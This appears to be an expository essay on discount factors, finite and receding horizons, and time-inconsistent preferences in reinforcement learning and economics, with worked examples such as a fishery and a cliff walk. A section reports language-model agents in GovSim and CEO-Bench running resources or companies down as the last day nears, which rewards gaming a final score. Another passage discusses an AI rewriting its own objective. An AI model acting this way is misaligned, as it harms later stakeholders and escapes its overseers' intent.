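In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) gives an example of coherent preferences that a fixed discount factor γ cannot represent. An agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one path at a time but cannot climb back up. The designer assigns a utility to each plan, and an engineer then looks for rewards that reproduce these utilities at γ = 0.9.

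| Plan | Stated utility | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path: jump to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path: stay one step, then jump | 70 | 70 |
| High path: jump to middle, then to low | 70 | 70 |
| High path: stay one step, then make both jumps | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 | −30 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | −20 |

To match the first five rows, one step on the middle path must earn 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and one step on the high path must earn 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Repeated forever, these rewards are worth −20 and −30, so the fixed γ reverses the designer's ranking of the last two plans. Changing γ doesn't help. The two rewards always differ by 10(1−γ), and repeating them forever divides this difference by 1−γ, so the middle path is always worth exactly 10 more.

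Pitis derives a more general rule from seven axioms. Four are the usual conditions for expected utility. The others require the agent to be indifferent between plans that differ only in situations that cannot arise, to rank later plans the same way before and after taking an action, and to care less and less about changes that begin later, with their effect tending to zero. From these it follows that

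value = R + Γ × expected value of what comes next

where the reward R and the discount Γ can both depend on the current state and action. If a step on the high path earns 25 and has Γ = 0.5, staying there is worth 25/(1−0.5) = 50, as the designer wanted.

Γ can even exceed 1. Suppose it is 1.2 on the high path, but each step carries a 50% chance of slipping to the middle path, where the best plan is worth 80. The value V of trying to stay on the high path then satisfies V = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5V + 40), which gives V = 182.5. The total is finite because the agent almost certainly slips eventually.

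Pitis also proves that, for any γ below 1, an engineer can choose rewards that give the best plan its correct value. But the reversal on the cliff shows that the ranking of inferior plans may still be wrong, which matters for any agent that fails to find the best one. The axioms would let a designer give the next ten thousand generations equal weight by setting Γ to 1, but they rule out equal weight forever, because the effect of a change must approach zero as the change moves further into the future.

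### Discounting only for the chance of extinction

One natural use of a variable discount is to track the chance that people survive to the next step. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, develop this idea in reply to Kenneth Arrow, who took Koopmans's result as a "strong argument" for discounting later generations. They point out that Koopmans seems to have had a single consumer in mind. More importantly, the argument assumes that an objective must rank every conceivable infinite stream, but humanity will almost certainly die out at some point.

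Expected total utility over an endless future can be finite without any pure time preference. Let σₜ be the probability that humanity survives to generation t, and nₜ the number of people in that generation if it exists. The expected number of people who ever live is the sum of σₜ × nₜ over all generations. Suppose this sum is finite and each person's utility lies between −B and B. Expected total utility is the sum of σₜ times the total utility of generation t, so its absolute value is at most B times the expected number of people. Because the bound applies to each person's utility rather than to the total, it does not make extra people count for less.

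The justification is a thought experiment in which an impartial chooser doesn't know which person they will be. With infinitely many possible people, the chooser cannot have an equal chance of being each one. Chichilnisky and colleagues instead make the chance of being a given person proportional to the probability that the person's generation will exist. Two equally good lives then count equally if both are lived, no matter when.

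The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, discounted future wellbeing only for the risk of human extinction, at 0.1 per cent a year. That rate implies a chance of about 9.5 per cent that humanity dies out within a century. It gives a life a thousand years from now 0.37 times the weight of a life today, compared with a few billionths at a rate of 2 per cent.

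Arrow also thought that equal treatment would require unacceptable sacrifices from people now, and extinction discounting only partly answers this objection. At a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a gain of one unit a year forever still justifies a sacrifice of 1,000 units today. Chichilnisky and colleagues reply that cheaper clean energy has reduced the sacrifices that climate policy requires. That may be true, but the reply would not apply to other investments that remained expensive.

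The requirement of a finite expected population also excludes some cases in which extinction is eventually certain. With a constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the requirement is not met if the population grows by 1 per cent a year indefinitely. Even without growth, it may not be met if a civilisation becomes steadily safer. For example, if the risk in year t is 1/(t+1), the chance of surviving beyond year t is also 1/(t+1). These chances add up to infinity, so the civilisation's expected future is infinite.

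### When the agent's choices change the risk

The 2020 paper assumes that human action has a negligible effect on the risk of extinction. It considers the risks from the ageing of the sun, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The 2018 version allows people some influence over the risk and ranks combinations of an extinction process and a stream of lives. This difference is crucial for an agent whose decisions could make extinction more or less likely.

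Suppose everyone's wellbeing adds up to one unit a year for as long as humanity survives. If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, the expected total is 1,000 units. If the agent can permanently halve that risk, the total becomes 2,000, so it would give up almost half of everyone's wellbeing in every year to do so. But if an engineer had turned the original risk into a fixed γ of 0.999 and left extinction out of the agent's model of the world, the agent would calculate a total of 1,000 whether or not it halved the risk, so it would give up no wellbeing to halve it.

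A designer who includes extinction in the model and also keeps γ at 0.999 counts the risk twice. The total is then about 500 units, and halving the risk raises it to 667, so the agent would give up only a quarter of everyone's wellbeing to halve the risk. To apply extinction discounting correctly, the designer should set γ to 1 and use the model to predict how each action affects survival, with a reward of zero once nobody is left.

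The agent's estimate of the background risk still matters a great deal. An action that adds one percentage point to next year's risk reduces expected value by 10 units if the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, but by only half a unit if it is 2 per cent, because the expected future is shorter. An agent that overestimates this risk would therefore accept dangers it should refuse. Removing all of next year's risk, however, is worth one unit at any constant rate, because a lower rate leaves less risk to remove but lengthens the expected future in the same proportion.

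If the agent could make the risk fall as 1/(t+1), its expected total would be infinite. Even a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance of achieving this would have an infinite expected total, so it would beat any plan with a finite expected total.

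## Finite horizons and the running down of resources at the end

An agent with a finite horizon gives no weight to the years beyond it, so it has no reason to leave anything for them. Suppose a community has 100 units of grain that never spoils, and each year's wellbeing is the square root of the amount people eat that year. An agent that maximizes total wellbeing over the next 100 years will hand out 1 unit a year, for a total wellbeing of 100, and leave nothing for year 101.

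Saving one unit for year 101 would reduce the wellbeing of the people of the first hundred years by about 0.5 in total and give the people of year 101 a wellbeing of 1. An agent that counted year 101 would save the unit, but an agent with an end date at year 100 counts only the loss, so it saves nothing. An agent with no end date that discounts wellbeing at 2 per cent a year would still set aside for year 101 about 2 per cent of what it hands out in year 1.

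Only grain eaten before the end date adds to the total, so the objective gives a reason to use up the stock by then, though it doesn't reward waste itself. The same holds for anything else that could outlast the end date, such as soil, machines, savings or a good reputation.

### A fishery with an end date

When the stock can grow, an agent has a reason to look after it for a while. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, illustrate this with a problem that Cliff and Vincent published in 1973. The density of fish is x and the fishing rate is u, which can be anything from 0 to 5. The stock changes at the rate x(5 − x − u), so without fishing it levels off at 5. The reward per unit of time is

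2xu − x − 2u

The catch is xu. The objective adds 2 for each unit of catch, and subtracts 2 for each unit of fishing and 1 for each unit of stock. It does not discount the future.

The best constant stock is 2.75. The agent maintains it by fishing at a rate of 2.25, which earns 5.125 per unit of time. (The earlier formula for a renewable stock would give 2.5 at a zero discount rate. The difference comes from the cost of fishing and the deduction for stock.) If the stock starts at 0.5, the agent doesn't fish until it has grown to 2.75. If it starts at 4.5, the agent fishes at the maximum rate of 5 until it has fallen to 2.75. In both cases, the agent then holds the stock at 2.75 until the end date nears, when it fishes at the maximum rate until time runs out.

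At a stock of 2.75, fishing at the maximum rate earns 14.75 per unit of time, nearly three times the steady income. Normally this would be a mistake because it leaves a smaller stock for later, but near the end date there is little time left for that to matter. The equations imply that the final burst lasts about 0.23 units of time and reduces the stock to 1.68. The agent doesn't start the burst earlier because that would take the stock below 1.68, where fishing at the maximum rate earns less than the steady 5.125.

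This burst adds about 0.93 to the agent's total. If people still want to fish after the end date, their best plan is to stop until the stock is back at 2.75, and they lose about 1.29 by waiting. So the agent's choice produces a gain for people before the end date but a larger loss for people after it.

### The turnpike property

Faulwasser and Grüne calculate the best plan for starting stocks of 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5, with horizons of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. All three plans spend their middle part at the same stock and the same fishing rate. Economists call this the turnpike property, after an American word for a toll road, because on a long enough journey it is best to drive to the fast road, stay on it most of the way, and leave only near the destination.

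More exactly, a problem has the turnpike property if the best plan stays close to one particular steady state except for a limited time, and that limit doesn't depend on the length of the horizon. Such a limit must exist however strictly "close" is defined. The final departure from the steady state is called the leaving arc. The definition doesn't require one, but the fishery has one, and it lasts 0.23 units of time whether the horizon is 2 or 2,000. A later end date therefore postpones the depletion but doesn't reduce it.

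In a stronger version of the property, the distance from the steady state at time t is at most

C(ρᵗ + ρᵀ⁻ᵗ)

where T is the end date, C is a constant and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Halfway through a long horizon, both terms are tiny. People who live long before the end date are then treated almost as they would be if there were no end date, and the people who lose are those who come after it.

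Faulwasser and Grüne trace the leaving arc to a mismatch in the value of an extra unit of fish. While the agent holds the stock at 2.75, one more unit would add about 1.27 to its later rewards, but at the end date it would add nothing.

An objective with an end date also carries no penalty for harm that occurs after that date. *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (Melhani, Grüne and colleagues, 2026) simulates a COVID-19 wave in a population of 60 million, using a model fitted to Italian data. The simulation starts with 22,822 people in hospital. Each day a controller sets the pace of vaccination and the rate at which the virus can spread, from 0.17 in a hard lockdown to 0.50 in a fully open economy. It minimises a total cost made up mainly of lost economic output, deaths, and hospital numbers above 25,000.

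Melhani and colleagues had the controller draw up single plans for 30, 60, 90 and 120 days. All the plans began with the same period of lockdown, and the longer plans extended it. But each plan reopened the economy too early as its last day approached, because the plan included no costs after that day. Melhani and colleagues call this a "greedy exit".

### Putting a price or a minimum on what is left

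One remedy is a terminal value, the worth that the designer assigns to whatever is left at the end date. In the fishery, the obvious choice is 1.27 per unit of fish, since that is what a unit is worth while the agent holds the stock steady. The agent then has no reason for a final burst of fishing, but other terminal values give different results.

| Terminal value per unit of fish | Stock at the end date |
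|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 |
| 0.64 | 1.95 |
| 1.27 | 2.75 |
| 2.55 | 4.12 |

A price set at half the right level saves only about a quarter of the fish that the final burst would otherwise remove. At twice the right price, the agent stops fishing for the last 0.27 units of time, so people living just before the end date get no fish, and the stock handed over is larger than anyone needs. Faulwasser and Grüne show a similar effect in a variant with a large reward for leftover fish, where the plan gives worse results near the end to collect that reward.

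The designer can instead impose a terminal constraint, a rule about what must be left at the end. In another variant, Faulwasser and Grüne require the final stock to be exactly 3. The best steady stock is 3.64, and the agent would have stayed there to the end without the rule, but the rule makes it run the stock down to 3. Requiring at least 3 would have avoided this.

A minimum also has problems. It protects only the amount the designer names, so in the original fishery a minimum of 2 would let the agent fish the stock down from 2.75 to 2. It also applies however much people must give up before the end date to meet it, and sometimes no plan can meet it. A stock that starts at 0.5 needs about 0.48 units of time to reach 2.75 even if nobody fishes, so a minimum of 2.75 cannot be met if the horizon is shorter than that.

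### Moving the end date forward

Engineers often use a receding horizon instead. The agent plans for a fixed window, carries out only the first step, and then replans for a window of the same length. Suppose the window in the fishery is 1 unit of time and the stock is at 2.75. Every plan includes a burst of fishing that begins 0.77 units of time after the plan is made. The agent never carries out the burst, because it postpones it each time it replans.

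A receding horizon works only if the window is long enough. With a window of 0.1, the whole plan lies inside what would have been the final burst of fishing. An agent that replans continually would then bring the stock down to about 1.63 and keep it there, instead of depleting it once at the end, and would earn about 2.6 per unit of time instead of 5.1.

The pandemic controller did much better. Melhani and colleagues ran it for 149 days, and it made a new 35-day plan each day. It kept the lockdown for about 45 days, then reopened gradually, and hospital numbers never reached 25,000. The researchers also tried windows from 7 to 70 days, and the total cost varied by less than 0.15 per cent. Even the 7-day window, which did worst, came close to the others because the hospitals were already so near the limit that the danger fell within a one-week plan. Such a short window probably wouldn't work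 as well against a threat that builds up slowly.

An agent can combine a receding horizon with a terminal value. In *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method for Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control*, Breiten and Pfeiffer (2018) base the terminal value on what the stock is worth at the best steady state, as with the 1.27 above. For problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, they prove that the gap between the agent's behaviour and the best plan shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer.

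Without a terminal value, the agent never makes an investment whose benefits all come after its window ends. With a receding window of five decades, the agent that manages the village's wood fells it today, just as it did with a fixed end date. If replanting had a cost and the new trees took ten decades to mature, the agent would decline to replant today and in every later decade. A fixed horizon of 30 decades would be better in this respect, because the agent would at least consider replanting during the first 20.

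*Pontryagin's Maximum Principle for Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems with Bounded Processes* (Tauchnitz, 2020) gives an example showing that a longer horizon can cause the opposite problem. People either consume or invest what an economy produces, and each unit they invest raises yearly output by one unit. With a discount rate of 2 per cent and a fixed end date, the best plan is to invest everything until about 1.01 years before the end, then consume everything. Moving the end date later also delays the consumption. In the limit, people invest everything forever and consume nothing, which is the worst possible plan.

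A receding horizon causes the same problem in this economy. If the window is one year, a unit of investment returns slightly less than one unit within the window, so the agent always consumes everything and the economy never grows. If the window is thirteen months, every plan begins with investment and leaves consumption until the end, but the agent only ever carries out the beginning of each plan, so nobody consumes anything.

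A receding horizon is less drastic for future people than a fixed end date, because the window moves forward and eventually includes everyone. But with a 50-year window, the wellbeing of people born in 2150 counts for nothing in any decision before 2100. If an agent buries waste in 2080 in containers that last 60 years, the leak in 2140 enters its plans only in 2090, when preventing it may be much more expensive. The same is true of short horizons that designers choose for safety.

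### Who sets the terminal value

A terminal value has to represent the value of everything that happens after the end date. Breiten and Pfeiffer note that if it equals the exact value of the best continuation, a receding horizon reproduces the best plan for the full problem. But a designer can calculate that value only after deciding how much later people's wellbeing counts and how many of them to expect. The objective therefore still includes an answer to the ethical question, which is easy to overlook because it is contained in a single number.

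In the fishery, 1.27 is the right price only if rewards after the end date matter as much as rewards before it. A designer who thought later rewards mattered half as much would set a price of roughly 0.64, and later people would inherit a stock of about 1.95. A designer who sets no terminal value has in effect decided that later rewards don't matter. The market price of fish would not show how much they should matter, because people born after the end date cannot bid and the price depends on what buyers alive today will pay.

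A terminal value also covers only what the designer thought to include. If it counts fish but not the riverbed where they spawn, the agent gains by wrecking the riverbed whenever doing so leaves more fish on the last day. If the terminal value depends only on stocks, the agent scores the same whether or not anyone is alive the next day to use them. An objective meant to serve later people would also have to value their survival, and any such value depends on a population axiology.

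### Language-model agents near a known end

Developers often test language models as agents on simulated tasks with a fixed last day. There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 about what the models do as that day approaches, and none of it cleanly isolates the effect of the end date.

Most of the direct evidence comes from GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a pool of up to 100 units. In each round, every agent privately chooses how much to take, and whatever is left doubles, up to 100. If the agents take 50 units in total each round, the pool always refills to 100. In the last round, they can take all 100 without reducing any later harvest.

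In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim for 120 rounds, ten times its usual length. They told each agent to maximise its long-run harvest, and gave some groups a prompt that helps agents work out a fair division without talking to each other. In the fishing game, agents with this prompt kept the fish stock full until the final rounds and then exhausted it. Yuan and colleagues call this the optimal ending because the game's length is fixed and known.

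The timing suggests that these agents were responding to the end date, but agents in GovSim also destroy the pool for other reasons. With the same prompt, half the runs had ended by round 12 in a version about a shared pasture and by round 28 in one about river pollution. The agents usually shared out the sustainable half of the pool, but in one round they shared out nearly all of it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups of language models in the original GovSim study failed to preserve the resource. An empty pool on the last day is therefore weak evidence that agents were responding to the end date, unless the pool was healthy until shortly before.

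The scoring of such games can itself favour depletion. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three language models wrote strategies for a 20-round game with a renewable resource. A group gets the maximum score if everyone shows restraint for 19 rounds and then takes as much as possible in the last, which leaves nothing. A group that shows restraint in all 20 rounds and leaves a full stock scores about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training models to do well on this measure would therefore reward them for emptying the stock at the end.

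Business simulations have the same feature. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has an agent run a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. The score is the company's cash on the last day, so customers, reputation and product quality are worth nothing at that point. In its best run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol built up a large customer base, let it shrink to zero by day 420, and finished with $11.3 million. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million and kept some customers into the final week. On day 469 it wrote code that lowered operations spending from $35,000 to $7,000 a week over the last five weeks.

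Both patterns are what we'd expect from agents that place no value on the company after day 500, but there are other explanations. A company that is losing customers needs less support, and GPT-5.6 Sol's customers were gone 80 days before the end. The model's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, so it did not reliably manage the company well even in the middle of the simulation. Chen and colleagues also tried a 50-day version, in which every model finished with less than its starting cash, but this doesn't show whether the models ran the company down on purpose.

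Agents can neglect later consequences even when no end date gives them a reason to. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), agents spent 90 days running a wholesale business that sold perishable goods. In 107 of 136 audited cases, they stocked less than 60 per cent of the demand they had forecast, and they seldom connected falling orders with earlier shortages. To separate this mistake from deliberate depletion, an experimenter could have the same agents run the same company twice, once with a score based only on final cash and once with a buyer who pays a fair price for the company on the last day.

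## Discount rates that change over time or differ between generations

An agent with a receding horizon can plan the same burst of fishing every day and never carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the agent prefers a plan now but will later prefer to abandon it, though it has learned nothing new. A constant γ with no horizon avoids the problem, because each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. Many people don't discount that way. In an example from *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but once the 30 days have passed they would rather take $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

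Hyperbolic discounting fits this pattern. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+κt), where κ determines how steeply the weight falls at first. Moghimi and colleagues show that when κ = 1, delaying a reward from now to the next step halves its weight, while delaying it from the ninth step to the tenth only multiplies its weight by 10/11.

Over long periods, a hyperbolic curve gives later people much more weight than an exponential one. With κ at 0.02 a year, the weight falls by about 2 per cent in the first year, as it does at a constant rate of 2 per cent. But a life a thousand years from now has a weight of 0.048, compared with a few billionths at the constant rate. The hyperbolic weights fall so slowly that they add up to infinity, so designers who want a finite total usually raise 1+κt to a power above 1.

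Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler version of hyperbolic discounting. The present has a weight of 1, and the following steps have weights of βγ, βγ², βγ³ and so on. When β (beta) is below 1, it reduces the weight of every future step by the same factor, so it measures present bias.

### A quarrel between three generations

Phelps and Pollak (1968) used this form in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* to model a line of generations, each of which cares about all later ones but cares more about itself. If γ is 1 and β is one half, each generation gives itself full weight and every later generation a weight of one half. Suppose a project would lower the second generation's wellbeing by 6 units and raise the third generation's by 10.

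The first generation values the project at ½ × (−6) + ½ × 10 = 2, so it wants the second to go ahead. The second generation values it at −6 + ½ × 10 = −1, so it refuses. They disagree because the first generation gives the second and third equal weight, while the second gives itself twice the weight of the third.

Generations like these can end up not saving even when all of them would prefer to save. Suppose the first generation can also pay 6 to give the second 10. If both pay, the first generation's score by its own measure is −6 + ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 1, the second's is 4 + ½ × 10 = 9, and the third's is 10. All three prefer this to no saving, where each scores zero. But the second generation scores higher by not paying, whatever the first has done. The first expects this, and paying would then give it a score of −6 + ½ × 10 = −1, so it doesn't pay either.

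Ordinary concern for descendants can produce the factor of one half. Galperti and Strulovici (2017), in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, study people who care about the total utility of every later generation, including the satisfaction each takes in its own descendants' lives. They find that the weight on one generation's consumption usually depends on what other generations consume, and that quasi-hyperbolic discounting is the only exception.

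For example, suppose each generation gives a weight of ½ to the total utility of the next generation and ¼ to that of the one after. The first generation then gives the third generation's wellbeing a direct weight of ¼, plus another ½ × ½ = ¼ because that wellbeing adds to the second generation's utility. The total is ½, the same as the weight on the second generation's own wellbeing. So concern that halves with each generation produces the weights in the example, and the generations disagree without any weakness of will.

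### Which weights never lead to a change of plan

Lattimore and Hutter let an agent use a different list of discount weights at each step. They write dₜᵏ for the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t, and they prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

dₜᵏ = αₖ × dₜ¹ for all t ≥ k

In other words, each later list must be a rescaled copy of what remains of the original. Rescaling changes no decision, because only the ratio between the weights on two dates matters. If that ratio changes, the agent would make some choice between rewards on those dates differently before and after the change. In the example, the first generation's weights on the second and third generations are ½ and ½, while the second generation's are 1 and ½, so the second list is not a rescaled copy of what remains of the first.

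If an agent applies the same discount curve at every step, measured from that step, only exponential discounting meets the condition. Robert Strotz reached the equivalent result in 1955. A fixed end date also meets the condition, but a receding horizon does not. With a fixed end date, the fishery agent plans its final burst from the beginning and then carries it out.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how badly this can turn out. An agent can take a reward only once, and the reward is worth ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second, ¾ at the third and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one always prefers to wait one more step, so it never takes the reward. An agent that instead discounts by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step waits two steps and takes ¾. Game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead but seldom have this problem, presumably because few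 games reward waiting in this way. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small departures from consistency cause only small losses, so rounding errors in γ do little harm.

A consistent agent can still become more patient with age if its weights depend on the date. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes power discounting, which gives step t a weight such as 1/t², where t is counted from the agent's first step. At step 1, the next step counts for a quarter as much as the current one, and at step 100 it counts for 98 per cent as much. But people at step 100 have one ten-thousandth of the weight of people at step 1. Consistency restricts how weights may change over time, but it doesn't set a minimum weight for anyone.

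### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

An inconsistent agent's behaviour depends on whether it foresees changing its mind. Suppose the earlier project, which takes 6 from the second generation and gives 10 to the third, also needs a contribution of 1 from the first.

| First generation | What happens | Effect on generations 1, 2 and 3 | First generation's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: expects the second to follow the plan | It pays 1, then the second refuses to pay | −1, 0, 0 | −1 |
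| Sophisticated: foresees the refusal | Nobody pays | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Committed: can bind the second | Both pay | −1, −6, +10 | 1 |

Lamont and colleagues simulated what looks like a naive agent. At any step it could take a reward of 4, or it could work through six steps towards a reward of 1,000. At one hyperbolic setting, its plan at every step was to take the 4 now and start the long task next. It never started, and earned 792 over 200 steps, whereas a patient policy earned 33,000. (By the formula they print, an agent with those settings should have started the long task at once, so the run is better as an illustration than as a test of the theory.)

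Lattimore and Hutter use game theory to model the sophisticated agent. They treat the agent at each step as a separate player, who chooses only that step's action and judges the result by that step's weights. They look for a policy from which no player would want to deviate alone, whatever has happened so far. If the game has a last step, they can find such a policy by working backwards from it, as the first generation does when it foresees the refusal. They prove that at least one such policy exists even when the game has no end, if the number of available actions is finite and the discounted value of the remaining steps tends to zero.

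But there may be several such policies. In the example of the growing reward, the two-step agent has two. It can take the reward at the first odd-numbered step, which earns it ½, or at the first even-numbered step, which earns it ⅔. The player at the first step can pick the better one here, but in general it isn't clear how the players would settle on a policy. Lattimore and Hutter consider this another reason to give an agent consistent weights.

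A committed agent restricts its own later choices. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* shows that consumers who discount hyperbolically have a reason to do this. In its model, they can hold an asset that they must start selling one period before they receive the money, so they can't spend it on impulse.

The essay *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* defines an agent as time-inconsistent if it would pay now to restrict what it can choose later. Others can exploit such an agent. In the original three-generation case, the first generation would pay up to 2 units for a contract that binds the second to the project, and the second would then pay up to 1 unit to cancel it. A trader who sold both the contract and the cancellation could collect 3 units without changing the project's status.

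### An agent that can rewrite its own objective

An AI system that could alter its own objective would not need a contract. Suppose it discounts hyperbolically with κ = 1 and yearly steps. Today it gives people in year 200 about half the weight of people in year 100, since 101/201 is about 0.5. If it does not alter its objective, in year 100 it will give people in year 200 only 1/101 of the weight of the people then alive, so its decisions will be bad by today's weights.

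The system can prevent this by writing today's weights into its objective, with a date attached to each. It then satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition and carries out the plan it thinks best today. The system needs some foresight to do this, because a naive agent expects to follow its plan anyway. An exponential discounter has no such reason to change its weights.

People alive at the time of the rewriting keep the full weight of 1, and people one year later keep ½, however often the agent plans afterwards. The rewriting does not make the agent an exponential discounter or an impartial one.

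The effects on later people are mixed. People in year 200 gain about fifty times as much weight relative to people in year 100. People in year 100 lose the priority an unaltered agent would have given them, as well as the chance to decide for themselves how much their successors should count. The preferences of the generation alive at the time of the rewrite bind everyone after it. If those preferences include a mistake, such as a weight of zero on everyone after 2300, the agent keeps the mistake.

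Moghimi and colleagues train agents to behave like the committed one. Their policies depend on the date as well as the situation, so an agent carries out the plan that was best by its initial weights. On Atari video games, these agents did better than an earlier kind of hyperbolic agent that ignored the date. In a game, that is plainly an improvement, because nobody new arrives halfway through with an interest in the outcome. (Whether training gives a system a lasting attitude to time that it would try to protect is a separate question.)

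### Several people with different discount factors

A group can be inconsistent even if every member discounts exponentially. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that adds up two objectives and can either play or work each day. A day of play earns 0.5 on the first objective, which has a discount factor γ of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3 on the second, which has a γ of 0.9.

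| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Seen from today, tomorrow's play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and tomorrow's work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. When tomorrow comes, play is worth 0.5 again and work only 0.3, so the agent plays. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

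Pitis proves that no method of combining objectives can meet all of the following conditions if the combined preferences ignore the past. The combined preferences must follow expected utility, be time-consistent, and be indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. The method must also work for any set of individual preferences and let each of them affect the result.

The proof uses a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, by which the combined value must be a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the two individuals' values. Under today's plan, the value of the future after one step is proportional to w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. If tomorrow's agent uses the original weights w₁ and w₂, it can agree with that plan in every case only if γ₁ = γ₂.

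Letting the weights depend on what has already happened solves this problem. After each step, the agent multiplies each individual's weight by that individual's discount factor. In the example, on the second day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Play is then worth 0.25 and work 0.27, as the agent expected, so it chooses work. An engineer needs to store only one extra number per objective. But the weights shift steadily towards the more patient objective, and after ten days play has less than 0.3 per cent of the weight of work.

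Economists had proved a similar impossibility result. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) consider people who must share one stream of consumption. They show that if discount factors differ at all, every efficient method of combining preferences is either time-inconsistent or a dictatorship, and that adding up everyone's utility produces present bias. This holds even if everyone gets the same enjoyment from the same consumption. In *Collective Time Preferences*, they apply the result to a single decision maker with several "personalities", a model that describes procrastinators well.

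*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports an experiment in which people chose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent.

In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency also requires the group to rank future streams the same way at every date. Without that requirement, a group can be consistent and still give weight to more than one person's preferences. Millner and Heal derive the same rule as Pitis, in which each person's weight shrinks in line with their discount factor. They also point out that the planners in the experiment made only one-off choices between fixed streams. To see whether people abandon plans,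 an experimenter would have to deliver the first period's outcome and then ask them to choose again.

Millner and Heal use an example to answer the objection that it is unfair for impatient people to lose influence over time. Twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent much of her share and Bertha has saved. A planner who went back to equal weights would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would think that wrong, because Ada has already enjoyed the money she spent. Millner and Heal show that the shifting weights are equivalent to fixed weights on each twin's lifetime utility, counted from the day of the inheritance.

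This defence depends on the same people being present throughout. In a second example, a country finds enough oil to last for generations, and its citizens disagree about how much future people matter. The impatient citizens of a later century haven't already had their enjoyment, so they can't have used up their claim. Millner and Heal expect that in practice each generation would decide afresh, using its own weights. They also describe an objective that adds up the lifetime utilities of everyone, whenever they are born. It is consistent, but the living would have to set aside their own opinions about how much later generations count.

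### Giving later generations a say

Pitis accepts that perfect consistency has a drawback, because a consistent agent carries out the first decision maker's preferences forever, even if nobody later shares them. Giving every generation a positive weight at the start does not help much, since with bounded utilities and infinitely many generations it still leads to what Chichilnisky called a dictatorship of the present. Pitis therefore proposes two compromises.

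Under N-step commitment, the current decision maker binds the agent for N steps, after which the weights return to their starting values and the next decision maker does the same. In the procrastination example, the agent plays once every N days. With N = 30, the first day's decision maker gets 3.19, close to the 3.20 from permanent control, while those on the following 29 days get between 2.8 and 3.0. The agent departs from its earlier plan only once every 30 days, but the decision maker on each reset day does better than those in between.

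Under historical discounting, which has no reset days, the agent keeps a share m of its past weights at every step and takes the remaining 1−m from the current generation's preferences. If m is 1, only the first generation's preferences ever count, and if m is 0, only the current generation's do. Pitis tests values in between on a version of the example in which, over the first ten steps, people shift from wanting to play every day to wanting to play once every ten days.

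| m | What the agent does | Value to the first decision maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At m = 0.98, decisions lose a little consistency at every step instead of all at once. The first decision maker gives up almost nothing, because it cares so little about what happens after day 50, and later ones eventually get the life they want. People in the transition lose out, because they spend weeks following preferences that nobody around them holds. If each step were a year, preferences written down today would still have about 13 per cent of their original influence after a century, before counting the shift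 towards patient objectives.

Both schemes divide decision-making power between generations, each of which has opinions about what happens at every date. Neither guarantees any weight to later people's wellbeing if the people deciding don't care about them. Both also need a common scale for comparing utilities across generations, and Pitis leaves the choice of that scale open as an ethical question. The impossibility would disappear if there were one correct discount factor that everyone ought to use.

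### Averaging weights and the lowest rate

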